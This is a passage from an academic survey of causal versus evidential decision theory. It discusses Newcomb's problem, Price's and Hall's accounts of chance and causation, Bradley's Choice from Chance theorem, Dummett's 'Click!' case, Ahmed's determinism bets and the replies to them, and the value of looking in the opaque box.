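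This reply helps less if one follows Lewis more closely. His dependency hypotheses specify only the chances here, so there is just one to consider, that the coin is fair. To value a bet under that hypothesis, the causalist still has to average over heads and tails, and Price asks which probabilities she should use. The chances favour betting on heads, while Satan's figures favour tails, but using his figures relies on the kind of news that Lewis meant to exclude. In the ticket case, buying is worth either 10 or −39, depending on which probabilities she uses.

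In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis set aside agents who think they can foresee the outcomes of chance processes, calling their cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In a 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, he wrote that it seemed "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for such a person. Price replies that Lewis can't leave the matter there, because Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence implies clear advice for someone who has to bet. Price also asks why anyone should trust causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem if it offers no guidance in other strange cases. This second objection is weaker, because Newcomb's predictor may be only a good judge of character, and a theory could apply to him without applying to prophecy.

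Price then adapts the coin case to match Newcomb's problem exactly. You can take an opaque box, or that box and $1,000. Someone will toss a fair coin at midnight, and tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The dominance argument can be made again, so a causalist could follow Satan's information when betting on the coin and still take both boxes, but Price wants to show that she shouldn't.

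### Unusual chances and unusual causes

Price's remedy comes from Ned Hall, who disagreed with Lewis about crystal balls. Hall denied that any evidence is inadmissible. He compared chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging how evidence bears on a question. Such an expert wouldn't ignore a reliable forecast. If a crystal ball shows tails, on Hall's view the chance of heads is low, however well balanced the coin is. Hall and Lewis would therefore make the same bets and disagree only about whether the chance is still 0.5.

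If Hall is right, the chance of heads given that you buy the ticket is about 1%, so buying it is worth −39 in both theories. The midnight coin's chance of landing tails is then 99% if you take one box and 1% if you take both. If causing something means raising its chance, taking one box helps cause the coin to land tails, and a causalist should take one box.

Price says the same about Newcomb's problem. He proposes that causation, too, is a kind of expert. On his view, something depends causally on an act just when a well-informed person deciding whether to perform the act should treat the act as evidence about that thing. So if a woman's choice of one box is evidence, from her own point of view, that the predictor filled it yesterday, then her choice influences what he did. She should then take one box according to both causal and evidential decision theory.

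Someone who dislikes backward causation can keep the ordinary notion of a cause. Price thinks she should then admit exceptions to causal decision theory, as Lewis admitted exceptions to the Principal Principle, and still take one box. He thinks it is a mistake to keep the ordinary notion and also insist that it always guides rational choice.

Price asks causalists to show why causation, as they understand it, should guide a person's choices when the evidence favours another act. Lewis had made a similar demand about chance. He objected to calling anything "chance" unless its proponents could show that knowing about it could constrain rational credence. Price compares two-boxers to someone who ignores Satan and keeps betting on heads. She loses repeatedly but calls the winners irrational for giving up an equal chance of a larger prize.

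This comparison won't persuade many two-boxers. The person who keeps betting on heads usually gets less than she would have got by betting on tails, but a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one box, at least in the ordinary sense of "would have". Price rejects that reading and holds that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have put the million in it. But a causalist has no reason to accept this unless she already accepts his account of causation.

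She could also accept Hall's view of chance without accepting all of Price's conclusions. Lewis and Bradley both hold that once something has happened, its chance is 1. The midnight coin hasn't landed yet, so the chance of tails can still depend on what she chooses. But the predictor finished his work yesterday, so the chance that the box contains the million is already 1 or 0. She could consistently take one box when the money depends on the midnight coin and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Some people will find that combination odd, but it isn't the contradiction Price attributes to Lewis.

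Price denies that his account has the absurd implication that a woman could rid herself of Fisher's gene by not smoking. He says that if she thinks her decision is evidence about the gene, she is mistaken about the evidence. He suggests imagining that a random device assigns people to smoke or abstain. If half the population has the gene, half of each group will have it, so on the earlier figures smoking is worth −17.5 and abstaining −27.5, the same values the causalist gets.

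For Newcomb's problem, the test gives different results for different predictors. If the predictor is a seer who can foresee what the random device will do, one-boxers still get rich. A predictor who relies on psychology would be right about only half of the random choices, so taking one box would be worth $500,000 and taking both $501,000. Price accepts that an evidentialist should take both boxes with the second kind of predictor. His view therefore recommends one-boxing only when the predictor can foresee the device's output, which nobody is known to be able to do.

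It isn't obvious why a person who isn't choosing at random should use the figures for people who are. Price answers that a person can't regard her own act as something to predict while she is still deliberating. If an earlier fact were supposed to settle what she will do, and she could discover it, she could then do the opposite. So she shouldn't regard her act as correlated with any earlier fact she could discover.

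This is close to Isaac Levi's view that people can't have credences about their own acts while deciding, and it faces a similar difficulty. People may be able to break a correlation without being likely to. For example, a gene that weakens willpower might still influence the choices of people who know about it. Price also admits that his account ties causation to free will, which will be a problem if one can exist without the other.

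### What causalists say about foreknowledge

Other causalists think that Lewis gave up too easily. Adam Bales wrote about chance, foreknowledge and causal decision theory in *The Pauper's Problem* (2016). In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for the theory. He argues that some of the supposed problems aren't problems at all, some are problems for theories about what would happen if things were different, and others are familiar problems for causalists in a new form.

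The $40 ticket is a useful example because a causalist could respond to it in any of these ways. She could buy the ticket and say there is no problem, since buying it would make her nearly certain of tails but wouldn't affect the coin. Gallow warns that our intuitions can mislead us when we control how confident we should be of something without controlling whether it happens. Still, her advice is hard to take when she agrees that 99% of the people who follow it will lose $40.

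She could instead take the forecast as information about what would happen if she bought the ticket. Gallow distinguishes the probability an outcome would have if you performed an act from the chance of that outcome conditional on the act. For heads, the first may be 1% and the second 50%. If she uses the 1%, buying is worth −39 and she should keep her money.

This seems the most natural response, but it requires an account of when to hold a forecast fixed while supposing that one acts differently. In Schwarz's example, people who ask what would have happened if Nazi Germany had built nuclear weapons set aside their knowledge that Hitler never used one. A causalist who holds the forecast about the coin fixed has to explain why it shouldn't be set aside too.

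The ticket can also resemble the psychopath button. Suppose the coin will land the same way whether or not she buys, and let *p* be her credence that she will. Then her credence in heads is 0.5 − 0.49*p*, and

$$U(\text{buy}) = 100\,(0.5 - 0.49p) - 40 = 10 - 49p$$

Buying looks good if she expects not to buy and bad if she expects to buy. The two options tie when she is about 20% confident that she will buy. Paul faces the same difficulty with the button, and causalists can apply whatever solution they prefer for his case to hers. On the rule that Gallow and Barnett proposed, she should keep her money, because she should expect to have lost 39 if she buys but to have missed out on only 10 if she doesn't.

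Some writers hope to avoid this problem by treating a choice as an intervention, like pushing a barometer's needle. They use causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with rules for what changes when someone intervenes. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that a person who sees her act as an intervention has reason not to treat it as evidence about anything it doesn't affect. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* disputes this, arguing that the theory of causal Bayes nets directly constrains chances, not a person's credences. Even someone who is certain of the chances may have foreknowledge that makes her intervention evidence about things it doesn't influence. The ticket seems to be such a case, since you can infer from buying it how the coin will probably land.

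### Saying "Click!" before opening the post

The British philosopher Michael Dummett described a stranger case in 1954. Suppose he finds, over several months, that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that nobody would have sent him a bill the day before.

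Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging Dummett twopence each time he says it. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so he would save twopence by keeping quiet either way. Yet if he keeps paying, he never gets a bill.

In 1954, Dummett called saying "Click!" only "quasi-causal", because he thought that causes start processes that lead to their effects. By 1964, he was willing to speak of backward causation. If a causalist accepts the later description, she should pay the twopence too. Price and Liu ask how she is supposed to choose between the two descriptions.

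She might use a test for causation that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why someone deciding whether to pay should care about the order of events. Or she might say that one thing causes another if it would be rational to do the first in order to get the second. Then she has to know whether paying is rational before she can tell whether it causes anything, so her theory can't help her decide. Price and Liu call this Dummett's dilemma, though Dummett never stated it himself.

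The causalist can't settle the dispute by asking what would have happened if Dummett had kept quiet. She says he would still have had no bill and would have saved twopence. He can answer that someone would have sent him a bill. Who is right depends on whether saying "Click!" influences the post, which is what they disagree about.

A causalist can answer that causes matter because she acts to make things better, and finding out that things are already good doesn't make them better. Price and Liu could rightly object that this takes the ordinary idea of "making" for granted. But an evidentialist who says that good news is a reason to act also takes something for granted.

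The feeling that Dummett should pay may also come from ordinary causal reasoning. After months of envelopes without bills, most people would suspect that saying "Click!" had some effect they didn't understand. The same suspicion matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a causalist has a credence of *c* that her choice does influence the prediction, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time if so. One-boxing is then worth 979,000 more if there is an influence and 1,000 less if there isn't, so the difference is

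$$979{,}000\,c - 1{,}000\,(1-c) = 980{,}000\,c - 1{,}000$$

She should take one box if *c* is more than about 0.001. A causalist who is even slightly unsure about backward causation can therefore agree with Price about what to do, without accepting his account of what causes are. She should take both boxes only if the description of the case makes her almost completely certain that there is no influence. Price and Liu think that a predictor with such a record gives her reason to doubt that there is none.

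### When the chances are known

Bradley's result in *Chance as a Guide to Life* reconciles the two theories without redefining causation, but only for a person who knows the relevant chances. It starts from a principle he calls Choice from Chance. If two acts can each lead to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and you know the chance of the good outcome given each act, you should choose the act with the higher chance. For example, if next month's rainfall has a better than even chance of exceeding 5 millimetres, and you can bet either way at even odds, you should bet that it will.

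Bradley combines this with an assumption he calls Expectationalism, which says that an act is worth choosing to the extent that its outcomes are good on average, weighted by their probability on the supposition that you perform it. He leaves open what kind of supposition this is, so evidentialists and causalists can both accept it. He also makes the technical assumption that you can always divide possibilities more finely, as you can divide a range of rainfall into narrower ones.

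From these assumptions, Bradley proves that if you are certain what the chances are given an act *A*, then for any proposition *X* that has a chance,

$$Cr_A(X) = ch(X \text{ given } A) = Cr(X \text{ given } A)$$

Here *Cr*<sub>A</sub> is your credence on the supposition that you do *A*, in whatever sense your decision theory requires. A causalist calculates with the credence on the left and an evidentialist with the one on the right. Both credences must equal the chance, so the two theories give the act the same value.

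A simple bet shows how the proof works. Suppose you know that heads and tails have equal chances, and you can bet on either for the same prize. By Choice from Chance, the two bets are equally good. But if your decision theory assigned heads a probability of only 0.3 on the supposition that you bet, then by that theory the bet on tails would be better. So it must assign heads a probability of 0.5.

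For other chances, you can compare the event with a draw from an urn. If rain has a 30% chance, then a bet on rain must be exactly as good as a bet on drawing one of 30 red balls from an urn of 100. Given such comparisons, your suppositional credences must rank events in the same order as the chances do. The order doesn't always determine the numbers, since someone who gives heads 0.7 and someone who gives it 0.6 both rank heads above tails. But if events can always be divided more finely, two sets of probabilities that rank everything alike must also agree about which events have a probability of one half. A theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker shows that the two sets are then identical.

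Bradley thinks this also shows that Lewis overrated the Principal Principle. Given Expectationalism, Choice from Chance implies a version of Lewis's rule that your credence should equal the chance when you know it. But that rule doesn't imply Choice from Chance, because a rule about credences can show that an act would be good news, while a causalist needs a further reason to choose it. Bradley's reason is that the chance of an outcome given an act measures how effectively the act brings about the outcome, and a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one.

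### Forecasts and views of chance that don't fit

The ticket looks like a counterexample to the theorem. You know that the chance of heads is 0.5, but your credence in heads given that you buy is only 0.01. In a similar case that Ahmed suggested to Bradley, armour improves a soldier's chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle who is never wrong tells him that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. Choice from Chance seems to imply that he should wear it, which would be a bad idea.

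Bradley replies that if the soldier is certain he will die if he wears armour, he should conclude that his chance of surviving in it is zero. By Choice from Chance, he should then leave it off. More generally, Bradley thinks people should follow the chances only if the chances reflect everything relevant that they know. You should therefore doubt that the ticket has an even chance of winning if you buy it. Hall treats the crystal ball the same way.

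The theorem therefore doesn't settle how someone who thinks the coin can remain fair should respond to a trusted forecast. Bradley accepts that if such cases are possible, rationality will sometimes conflict with Choice from Chance. Rationality would then also conflict with the mainstream theories of choice under risk, which all respect a more general version of the principle.

Whether such cases are possible depends on what chance is. Some people think a coin's shape and balance fix its chance of landing tails. Bradley imagines that someone makes a fair coin land tails whenever you toss it, by controlling its flight. If the chance depends only on the coin, it is still 0.5, and an evidentialist who knows about the interference has a good reason to reject Choice from Chance. Bradley thinks it is more natural to say that the chance depends on the whole situation and so isn't 0.5.

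Causalists can have a different reason to reject the principle. Frequencies can reflect mere correlation, as in the aptitude test, and chances might too on Lewis's later account. On that account, chances come from the best system of probabilistic laws for describing the world, and that system may include conditional chances that don't match what causes what. A causalist who accepts the account could deny that the chance of an outcome given an act always measures the act's effect. Bradley would give up such views of chance before he gave up Choice from Chance. This is reasonable if one wants chance to guide decisions, but Lewis had other reasons for his account, and they still count even though following it sometimes leads to awkward choices.

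### What remains in dispute about smoking

If we set forecasts aside and accept Bradley's assumptions, it is easier to see what evidentialists and causalists still disagree about. The woman who might have Fisher's gene faces one of two sets of chances, and both sides agree on the value of each act under either set.

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Value of smoking | −40 | 5 |
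| Value of abstaining | −50 | −5 |
| Evidentialist's weights for smoking | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evidentialist's weights for abstaining | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Causalist's weights for both acts, if she is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both theories use the same values in the top two rows, so their whole disagreement comes from the weights. The evidentialist treats each act as evidence about which chances the woman faces, and the causalist doesn't.

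Bradley doesn't take a side, and his theorem can't settle the disagreement because it applies only when the woman knows the chances. A causalist like Skyrms uses the same weights for both acts because he regards the chances given each act as a feature of the world that her choice doesn't alter. An evidentialist can agree about the chances but point out that the weights are credences, and that supposing she smokes gives her a reason to change those credences.

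A person who accepts Choice from Chance already agrees that the woman should smoke whichever set of chances she faces. As with the sealed envelope, an evidentialist then has to explain why not knowing which set she faces should make her abstain. The causalist can't make the same argument about Paul's button, because the better act there depends on whether Paul is a psychopath. Even someone who accepts all of Bradley's assumptions still has to decide how much weight to give each possibility.

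## Betting on the past in a deterministic world

Once a person who might have Fisher's gene notices her urge to smoke, smoking sometimes gives her no further evidence that she has the gene. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, describes a bet where noticing things about herself wouldn't stop her act from being evidence about the past, because the laws of nature connect the two directly.

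In Ahmed's story, Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie must take one of two bets on P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | −$1 |
| Second bet | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist, so she believes that the past and the laws of nature settle everything she does, and that she still acts freely. Before she chooses, Billy tells her that P is true if the past causes her to take the second bet, and false if it doesn't. The bet and its payoffs are the same in Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

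She can't influence the past, so a causalist uses her present credence in P. If this is *p*, then

$$U(\text{first}) = 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$$

$$U(\text{second}) = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$$

and the first bet is better by 9 whatever *p* is. But if she takes the first bet, the past can't have determined that she would take the second, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. The news values are therefore −1 and 1, with no uncertainty in either. A bookie could take a dollar from a causalist as often as she was willing to play.

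If Suzie takes the first bet and loses her dollar, a causalist will tell her that she would have lost $10 by taking the second. But the past and the laws of nature together ruled out the second bet, so a law would have had to fail for her to take it given the same past. Ahmed uses this point to redescribe the choice.

| | The laws hold | A law fails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$1 | $10 |
| Second bet | $1 | −$10 |

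Suzie is certain that the laws will hold, so on this description the causalist is telling her to bet against a certainty.

### Affirming the laws of nature

In a companion case Ahmed published in 2013, a woman has strong evidence for L, a deterministic system of laws, and must affirm or deny it. She values saying something true at 1 and something false at 0. She can't influence whether L is true, and her choice gives her no evidence about it. If she is 90% confident of L, affirming has a news value of 0.9 and denying has a news value of 0.1.

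A causalist has to ask what would happen if she did each of the acts open to her. On Lewis's account, we answer by keeping the past as it was and allowing a small violation of the laws of nature just before the act.

| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | True | True |
| L is true and she will deny it | False | False |
| L is false | False | True |

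The top row is strange because L is true and she will affirm it, but if she had denied it with the same past, L would have been false and her denial true. If she is equally likely to affirm and to deny, affirming has a causal expected utility of 0.45 and denying has 0.55. The difference is 0.1 in favor of denying however likely she is to affirm, so the causalist tells her to deny a theory that she is 90% confident is true.

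### Why evidentialists are on strong ground

The usual reasons for ignoring what an act reveals do not apply to Suzie. The tickle defence shows that evidentialists often agree with causalists about people who know their own motives. But even if Suzie knew all her desires and how strong each one was, taking the first bet would still prove that P is false, as long as she was unsure what she would do.

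Causalists can also dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Jeffrey said only a "space cadet" would believe in such a predictor. But many sensible people believe in determinism, and Ahmed thinks a decision theory should give them good advice. He also reports more agreement about the bets than Newcomb's problem has ever produced. Everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred the second bet, and the causalists among them denied that their theory recommended the first.

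They may have been right about the bet as they understood it. In the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz argues that the wording of P matters a great deal. If P is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take the second bet, then P is true only if she takes that bet. She can make P false by taking the first, so P isn't outside her control, and a causalist will tell her to take the second. A causalist will give the same advice if Billy settles the bets by watching what she does, because her payoff then depends on her act.

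In Ahmed's more exact version, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that Suzie will lower her hand, which is how she takes the second bet. Schwarz thinks the phrase "the actual world" causes a separate problem. He imagines a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. It sounds impossible to lose, but if you had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, and by that standard you would have won. Causal decision theory can then seem to recommend betting against a logical truth, but the fault lies in the sentence, which expresses two different propositions.

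To avoid this, P has to be a claim only about how matter was arranged thousands of years ago, with no mention of what Suzie does or which world is actual. That version looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards the first bet. People in Ahmed's informal polls may have been judging a bet on their own behaviour, so the polls are weaker evidence than they seem. But Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the woman should affirm the laws, and he regards that case as the real challenge.

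### Keeping the past or keeping the laws

*Decision-making under determinism* explains the difficulty behind both cases. Suzie can't influence the past or the laws of nature, so a causalist wants to hold both fixed. But together the past and the laws determine what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still consider doing something else.

Lewis held the past fixed and allowed the laws to differ when considering what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise. The philosopher Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only microscopically. On his view, if Suzie had taken the other bet, the world would always have been slightly different, and P would have had a different truth value. Combined with this view, causal decision theory recommends taking the second bet and affirming the laws. Schwarz objects that her act still wouldn't cause the good past,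 so it's unclear why that past should count in favour of the act.

This solution also has a counterexample. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps the payoffs but changes P to the proposition that the laws, whatever they may be, combined with the actual state of the universe yesterday, determine that she takes the second bet. Someone who holds the laws fixed must now treat P as fixed too, so the first bet is again better by 9. A causalist therefore faces a counterexample whether they hold the past or the laws fixed.

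A causalist could say instead that Suzie does influence the past. On Price's view of causation, her act would count as a cause of P, and she should take the second bet. Ahmed replies that every act would then influence every past event that helped determine it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation.

### Defending the causal theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce, Melissa Fusco and Calum McNamara have defended causal decision theory against Ahmed, while Adam Elga, Kment, and Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson have proposed amendments.

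Joyce's 2016 defence concerns someone who is highly confident of determinism but not certain. If determinism is true, only one bet is compatible with the past and the laws, so Joyce thinks this person has no real choice. He concludes that she should deliberate as if determinism were false, which makes the first bet better. Kment answers with another pair of bets. One pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone nearly certain of determinism should obviously take the first of these new bets, but someone who deliberates as if it were false will take the second to gain $1. It is also unclear what Joyce would advise Suzie, who is certain of determinism.

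In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga shows that causalists have few options. If a theory values an act by the credences a person should have on the supposition that she performs it, the theory cannot recommend both affirming the laws and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

With the payoffs of 1 and 0, affirming L is better only if her credence in L supposing she affirms and her credence in L supposing she denies add up to more than 1. Let *h* be her credence that the past, together with L, implies that she will affirm. A causalist's credences about the past don't change when she supposes an act. If she supposes that she affirms, L can be true only if the past is of that kind, so her credence in L is at most *h*. If she supposes that she denies, her credence in L is at most 1 − *h*. The sum can't exceed 1, so affirming is never better.

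Fusco replied to Elga in 2023. She treats the laws as a predictor of the woman's choice and lets the woman's credences change with her inclination, as Paul's did when he leaned towards the button. The drawback is that Fusco's advice then depends on how likely the woman thinks she is to choose each option, which Gallow considers a defect in ordinary causal decision theory.

McNamara blames a neglect of context. When people ask what would have happened, they sometimes hold the past fixed and sometimes the laws, and he builds this flexibility into the theory. In his example, you can accept or decline a bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and loses $1 otherwise. A determinist who accepts is certain to win. But if she holds the past fixed and has a credence of *p* that she will accept, accepting has an expected value of 2*p* − 1 dollars, so she will decline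 if she expects to decline. Changing the context can remove this absurdity, but the theory then needs a rule for which context to use when deliberating, and that rule needs a justification beyond giving the advice we already wanted.

### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson first proposed that a person considering an act should ignore any result if she is certain that getting it by that act would break the laws of nature. Suzie then ignores winning the first bet and losing the second, so she compares −1 for the first bet with 1 for the second.

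Kment shows that this isn't enough. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising your arm is a bet that either the coin landed heads or the past determined that you would keep your arm down. Keeping it down is a bet that the coin landed tails and the past determined that you would keep your arm down. Each bet pays $1 if you win and nothing otherwise. Given determinism, raising your arm wins only if the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins only if the coin landed tails. You should therefore keep it down, which gives you a 60% chance of winning the dollar. But winning and losing are both possible with each act, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule doesn't remove anything. The causal calculation treats the whole past as fixed and makes raising your arm better by an expected $0.40.

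Their proposal also left the case of the laws unsolved. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* traces the problem to the usual account of what would have happened, which makes deterministic laws "modally fragile", meaning that they would have been different if the agent had acted differently. It offers two remedies. One includes impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same and rule that act out. The other describes the decision in terms of what the laws actually are, so that they can't vary with her act. Kment objects that their view needs one repair for the past and a different one for the laws, and that the coin example defeats even the combination with impossible worlds.

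### Kment's proposal

Kment accepts Ahmed's main verdicts but thinks causalists have misunderstood why causes matter. Suppose pressing a button on your desk would improve the world, but Mary is certain to press an equivalent button later. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it. For Kment, causes matter because you can use them to identify which facts your decision doesn't affect, and you should hold all those facts fixed, including the past and the laws of nature.

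Kment defines an act's real value as its value given all the facts the agent's decision doesn't affect, as they actually are. An agent who doesn't know all these facts can average over the possibilities, much as Lewis and Skyrms recommended. But if the past and the laws rule an act out, it has no real value, because it can't occur alongside all the facts she is holding fixed. Ordinary causal decision theory evaluates such an act by considering a nearby world where a law fails. Kment instead has her evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect.

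Taking the first bet is compatible with the past and the laws only if they determine that Suzie takes it. If they do, P is false and the bet is worth −1. By the same reasoning, the second bet is worth 1.

Kment proves that his rule mixes the two older theories. Let *d* be the person's credence that facts outside her influence determine her choice, on the assumption that the act *A* is compatible with them. Then *A* is worth

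$$d \cdot V(A \text{ if determined}) + (1-d)\cdot U(A \text{ if not determined})$$

She uses evidential decision theory for the possibility that those facts determine her choice, causal decision theory for the possibility that they don't, and an average of the two if she is unsure.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose an agent's present credence that the opaque box is full is one half. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, the expected value of taking one box is $500,000 and that of taking both is $501,000. If she is certain that something does, the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000. Let *d* be her credence that something determines her choice. If *d* is the same for both acts, taking one box is better once *d* exceeds 1/980, or about 0.001. Hardly anyone can be that sure that determinism is false, so on Kment's theory almost everyone should,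 in practice, take one box. This recommendation is how the theory avoids Elga's result, but causalists will consider it a serious drawback.

The theory also lets a small difference in chance greatly change the values of her acts. Suppose she is certain that the past gives one of her two acts a chance of 0.99, then revises this to 0.999, and then to 0.9999. The values of the acts remain $500,000 and $501,000. When she concludes that the past determines her act completely, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her credences given that an act is compatible with the past jump at the same point, so the values should jump too. This explains where the jump comes from, but someone who finds it strange that a one-in-ten-thousand chance should matter so much may find the jump in those credences equally strange.

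Kment also disagrees with Ahmed about one version of the laws case. A woman has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and determines that she will deny it, and 0.1 that L is true and determines that she will affirm it. She has a credence of 0.3 that L is false and nothing determines her choice, in which case she has a one in seven chance of affirming. She is 70% confident of L, and neither affirming nor denying it would give her evidence about whether it is true, so an evidentialist tells her to affirm. For Kment, affirming is worth 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1/4, because he sets aside the possibility that she is determined to deny L. Denying is worth 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or 1/3, because he sets aside the possibility that she is determined to affirm it. She should therefore deny a theory she thinks is probably true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but I suspect most people would see it as an objection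 to his view.

### Chances of zero and one

On Lewis's view, an event's chance at any time depends on the laws and on history up to that time. He accepted that if determinism is true, every past and future event already has a chance of 0 or 1, because history and the laws settle everything. A determinist can still be 50% confident that a coin will land heads, but that is only her credence, and the chance of heads is 0 or 1 even before the toss.

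The chance form of causal expected utility is then undefined for Suzie. She is considering two hypotheses, one on which her chance of taking the first bet is 1 and another on which her chance of taking the second is 1. To value the first bet under the second hypothesis, she needs the chances of its outcomes given that she takes it. But her chance of taking it is 0 on that hypothesis, so calculating them would mean dividing by zero. The evidentialist avoids this problem because she gives the second hypothesis no weight on the assumption that she takes the first bet, while the causalist weights it by her current credence in it.

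Schwarz notes that Skyrms's version of causal decision theory likewise doesn't settle whether to affirm the laws. He is tempted to accept this and say there is no fact about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases. Ahmed objects to any reply on which the theory doesn't apply to people whose acts the past determines, because evidence for determinism would then be evidence that the theory doesn't apply to us.

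He also thinks the problem remains if the laws involve genuine chances. Suppose they make some past condition Q 20% credible given that Suzie takes the first bet, and 80% credible given that she takes the second.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $3 | −$1 |
| Second bet | $1 | −$3 |

The first bet is better by 2 in each column, but its news value is −0.2, while the second bet's is 0.2. Causalists can resist this version more easily. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and Suzie is no longer certain to lose by taking the first bet.

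### Credences about one's own choice

In the original case, Suzie is certain of determinism, so her credence in P equals her credence that she will take the second bet. Levi, and Wolfgang Spohn before him in 1977, objected to credences about one's own present acts, and that objection therefore applies to P as well. If they are right, neither bet has a definite causal expected utility, as with pressing Paul's button. Here, though, the first bet is still better by 9, because the difference would be the same at any credence in P.

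The British philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without any definite degree of belief in the second. Suzie, for example, can see that P is false if she takes the first bet, however likely she is to take it. Evidentialists therefore may not be worse off, even though the usual definition of a conditional credence divides by the credence in the act.

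In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) use Ramsey's theory to explain what Levi and Spohn had in mind. Ramsey measured credences by the bets a person will accept. Suppose someone offers Suzie $20 if she takes the second bet and nothing if she doesn't. This adds $20 to the second bet's payoff. If she then takes it, she shows that she likes money, but not how confident she was beforehand. The difficulty arises only for the choice she is making now. She can bet on what she will do next year, because she can treat her future self much as she would another person.

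Liu and Price don't think this shows that credences about one's present acts are impossible. They imagine a man whose phone tracks how likely he is to do various things. If we count the phone's figures among his credences, he has credences about the choice he is making. Whether Levi's claim is true therefore depends on what we count as an agent and as a credence.

Joyce allows people to have credences about their present acts, but he doesn't require those credences to follow the earlier evidence. In his view, a person who regards herself as free can set aside evidence about what she is likely to do, because her decision will give her new and better evidence. Liu and Price argue that this is close to what Levi meant. Ramsey would use the word "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's act. Both sides agree that someone asked what she is about to do should normally answer by working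 out what to do, just as someone asked whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window instead of examining her mind.

They make a good case that much of the dispute is about words. But Suzie's bet shows that Joyce's freedom to ignore evidence about one's own choice can extend to evidence about the distant past. Suppose a physicist gives her excellent evidence that the distant past determined that she would take the second bet. If she is certain of determinism and sets this aside as evidence about her choice, she must also set it aside as evidence about P to stay consistent. She would then be ignoring good evidence about the world thousands of years ago because she hasn't yet decided which hand signal to give Billy.

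## Paying to avoid bad news

Critics of evidentialism say that an evidentialist will pay to avoid getting evidence. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that causalists ignore evidence they already have about their own choices. Lewis accused evidentialists of managing the news instead of improving the world. We can test this charge with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the woman can open the opaque box before she chooses.

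### Opening the opaque box

Suppose the predictor knew about this option and took it into account when he forecast what she would finally take. If an evidentialist looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice can no longer tell her anything about the contents and both boxes hold $1,000 more than one. If she doesn't look, she will take one box. She knows this about herself, so with a 99% reliable predictor the news values are

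$$V(\text{look}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

$$V(\text{don't look}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

and she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut. Schwarz sets a milder version as an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, where the reader has to show that an evidentialist would pay the predictor £500 not to reveal what is inside.

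| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She pays $979,000 and takes one box | $21,000 | −$979,000 |
| She looks and takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Paying leaves her $980,000 worse off in each column. In the original problem she gave up only $1,000 in each column, so paying seems a much bigger mistake, if it is one. But an evidentialist should already accept a sacrifice of this size. If the transparent box held $979,000 instead of $1,000, taking both boxes would have a news value of $989,000 and taking one would still have a news value of $990,000, so she would leave the $979,000 behind. Her original reason for taking one box therefore also leads her to pay, and anyone who finds the payment absurd has grounds to doubt that reason.

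A causalist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking and not looking have the same causal expected utility. She might look out of curiosity, but she wouldn't pay anything to look or to avoid looking.

The evidentialist worries about looking in the closed box because people who look go on to take both boxes, and the predictor usually leaves the closed box empty for those people. Her calculation counts only dollars, not how she would feel on seeing an empty box, and once she had chosen one box she would be happy for anyone to open it. The phrase "managing the news" is therefore not quite fair to her, since it suggests that she wants to spare herself disappointment, as people may do when they seek out signs that their hearts are healthy.

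Her advice therefore depends on what the predictor was trying to forecast. If he considered only what she would choose with the box closed, looking is no sign that the box is empty. She can be 99% confident that she will see the million, and she can then take both boxes. Looking is worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $991,000, and she would pay up to $1,000 to look.

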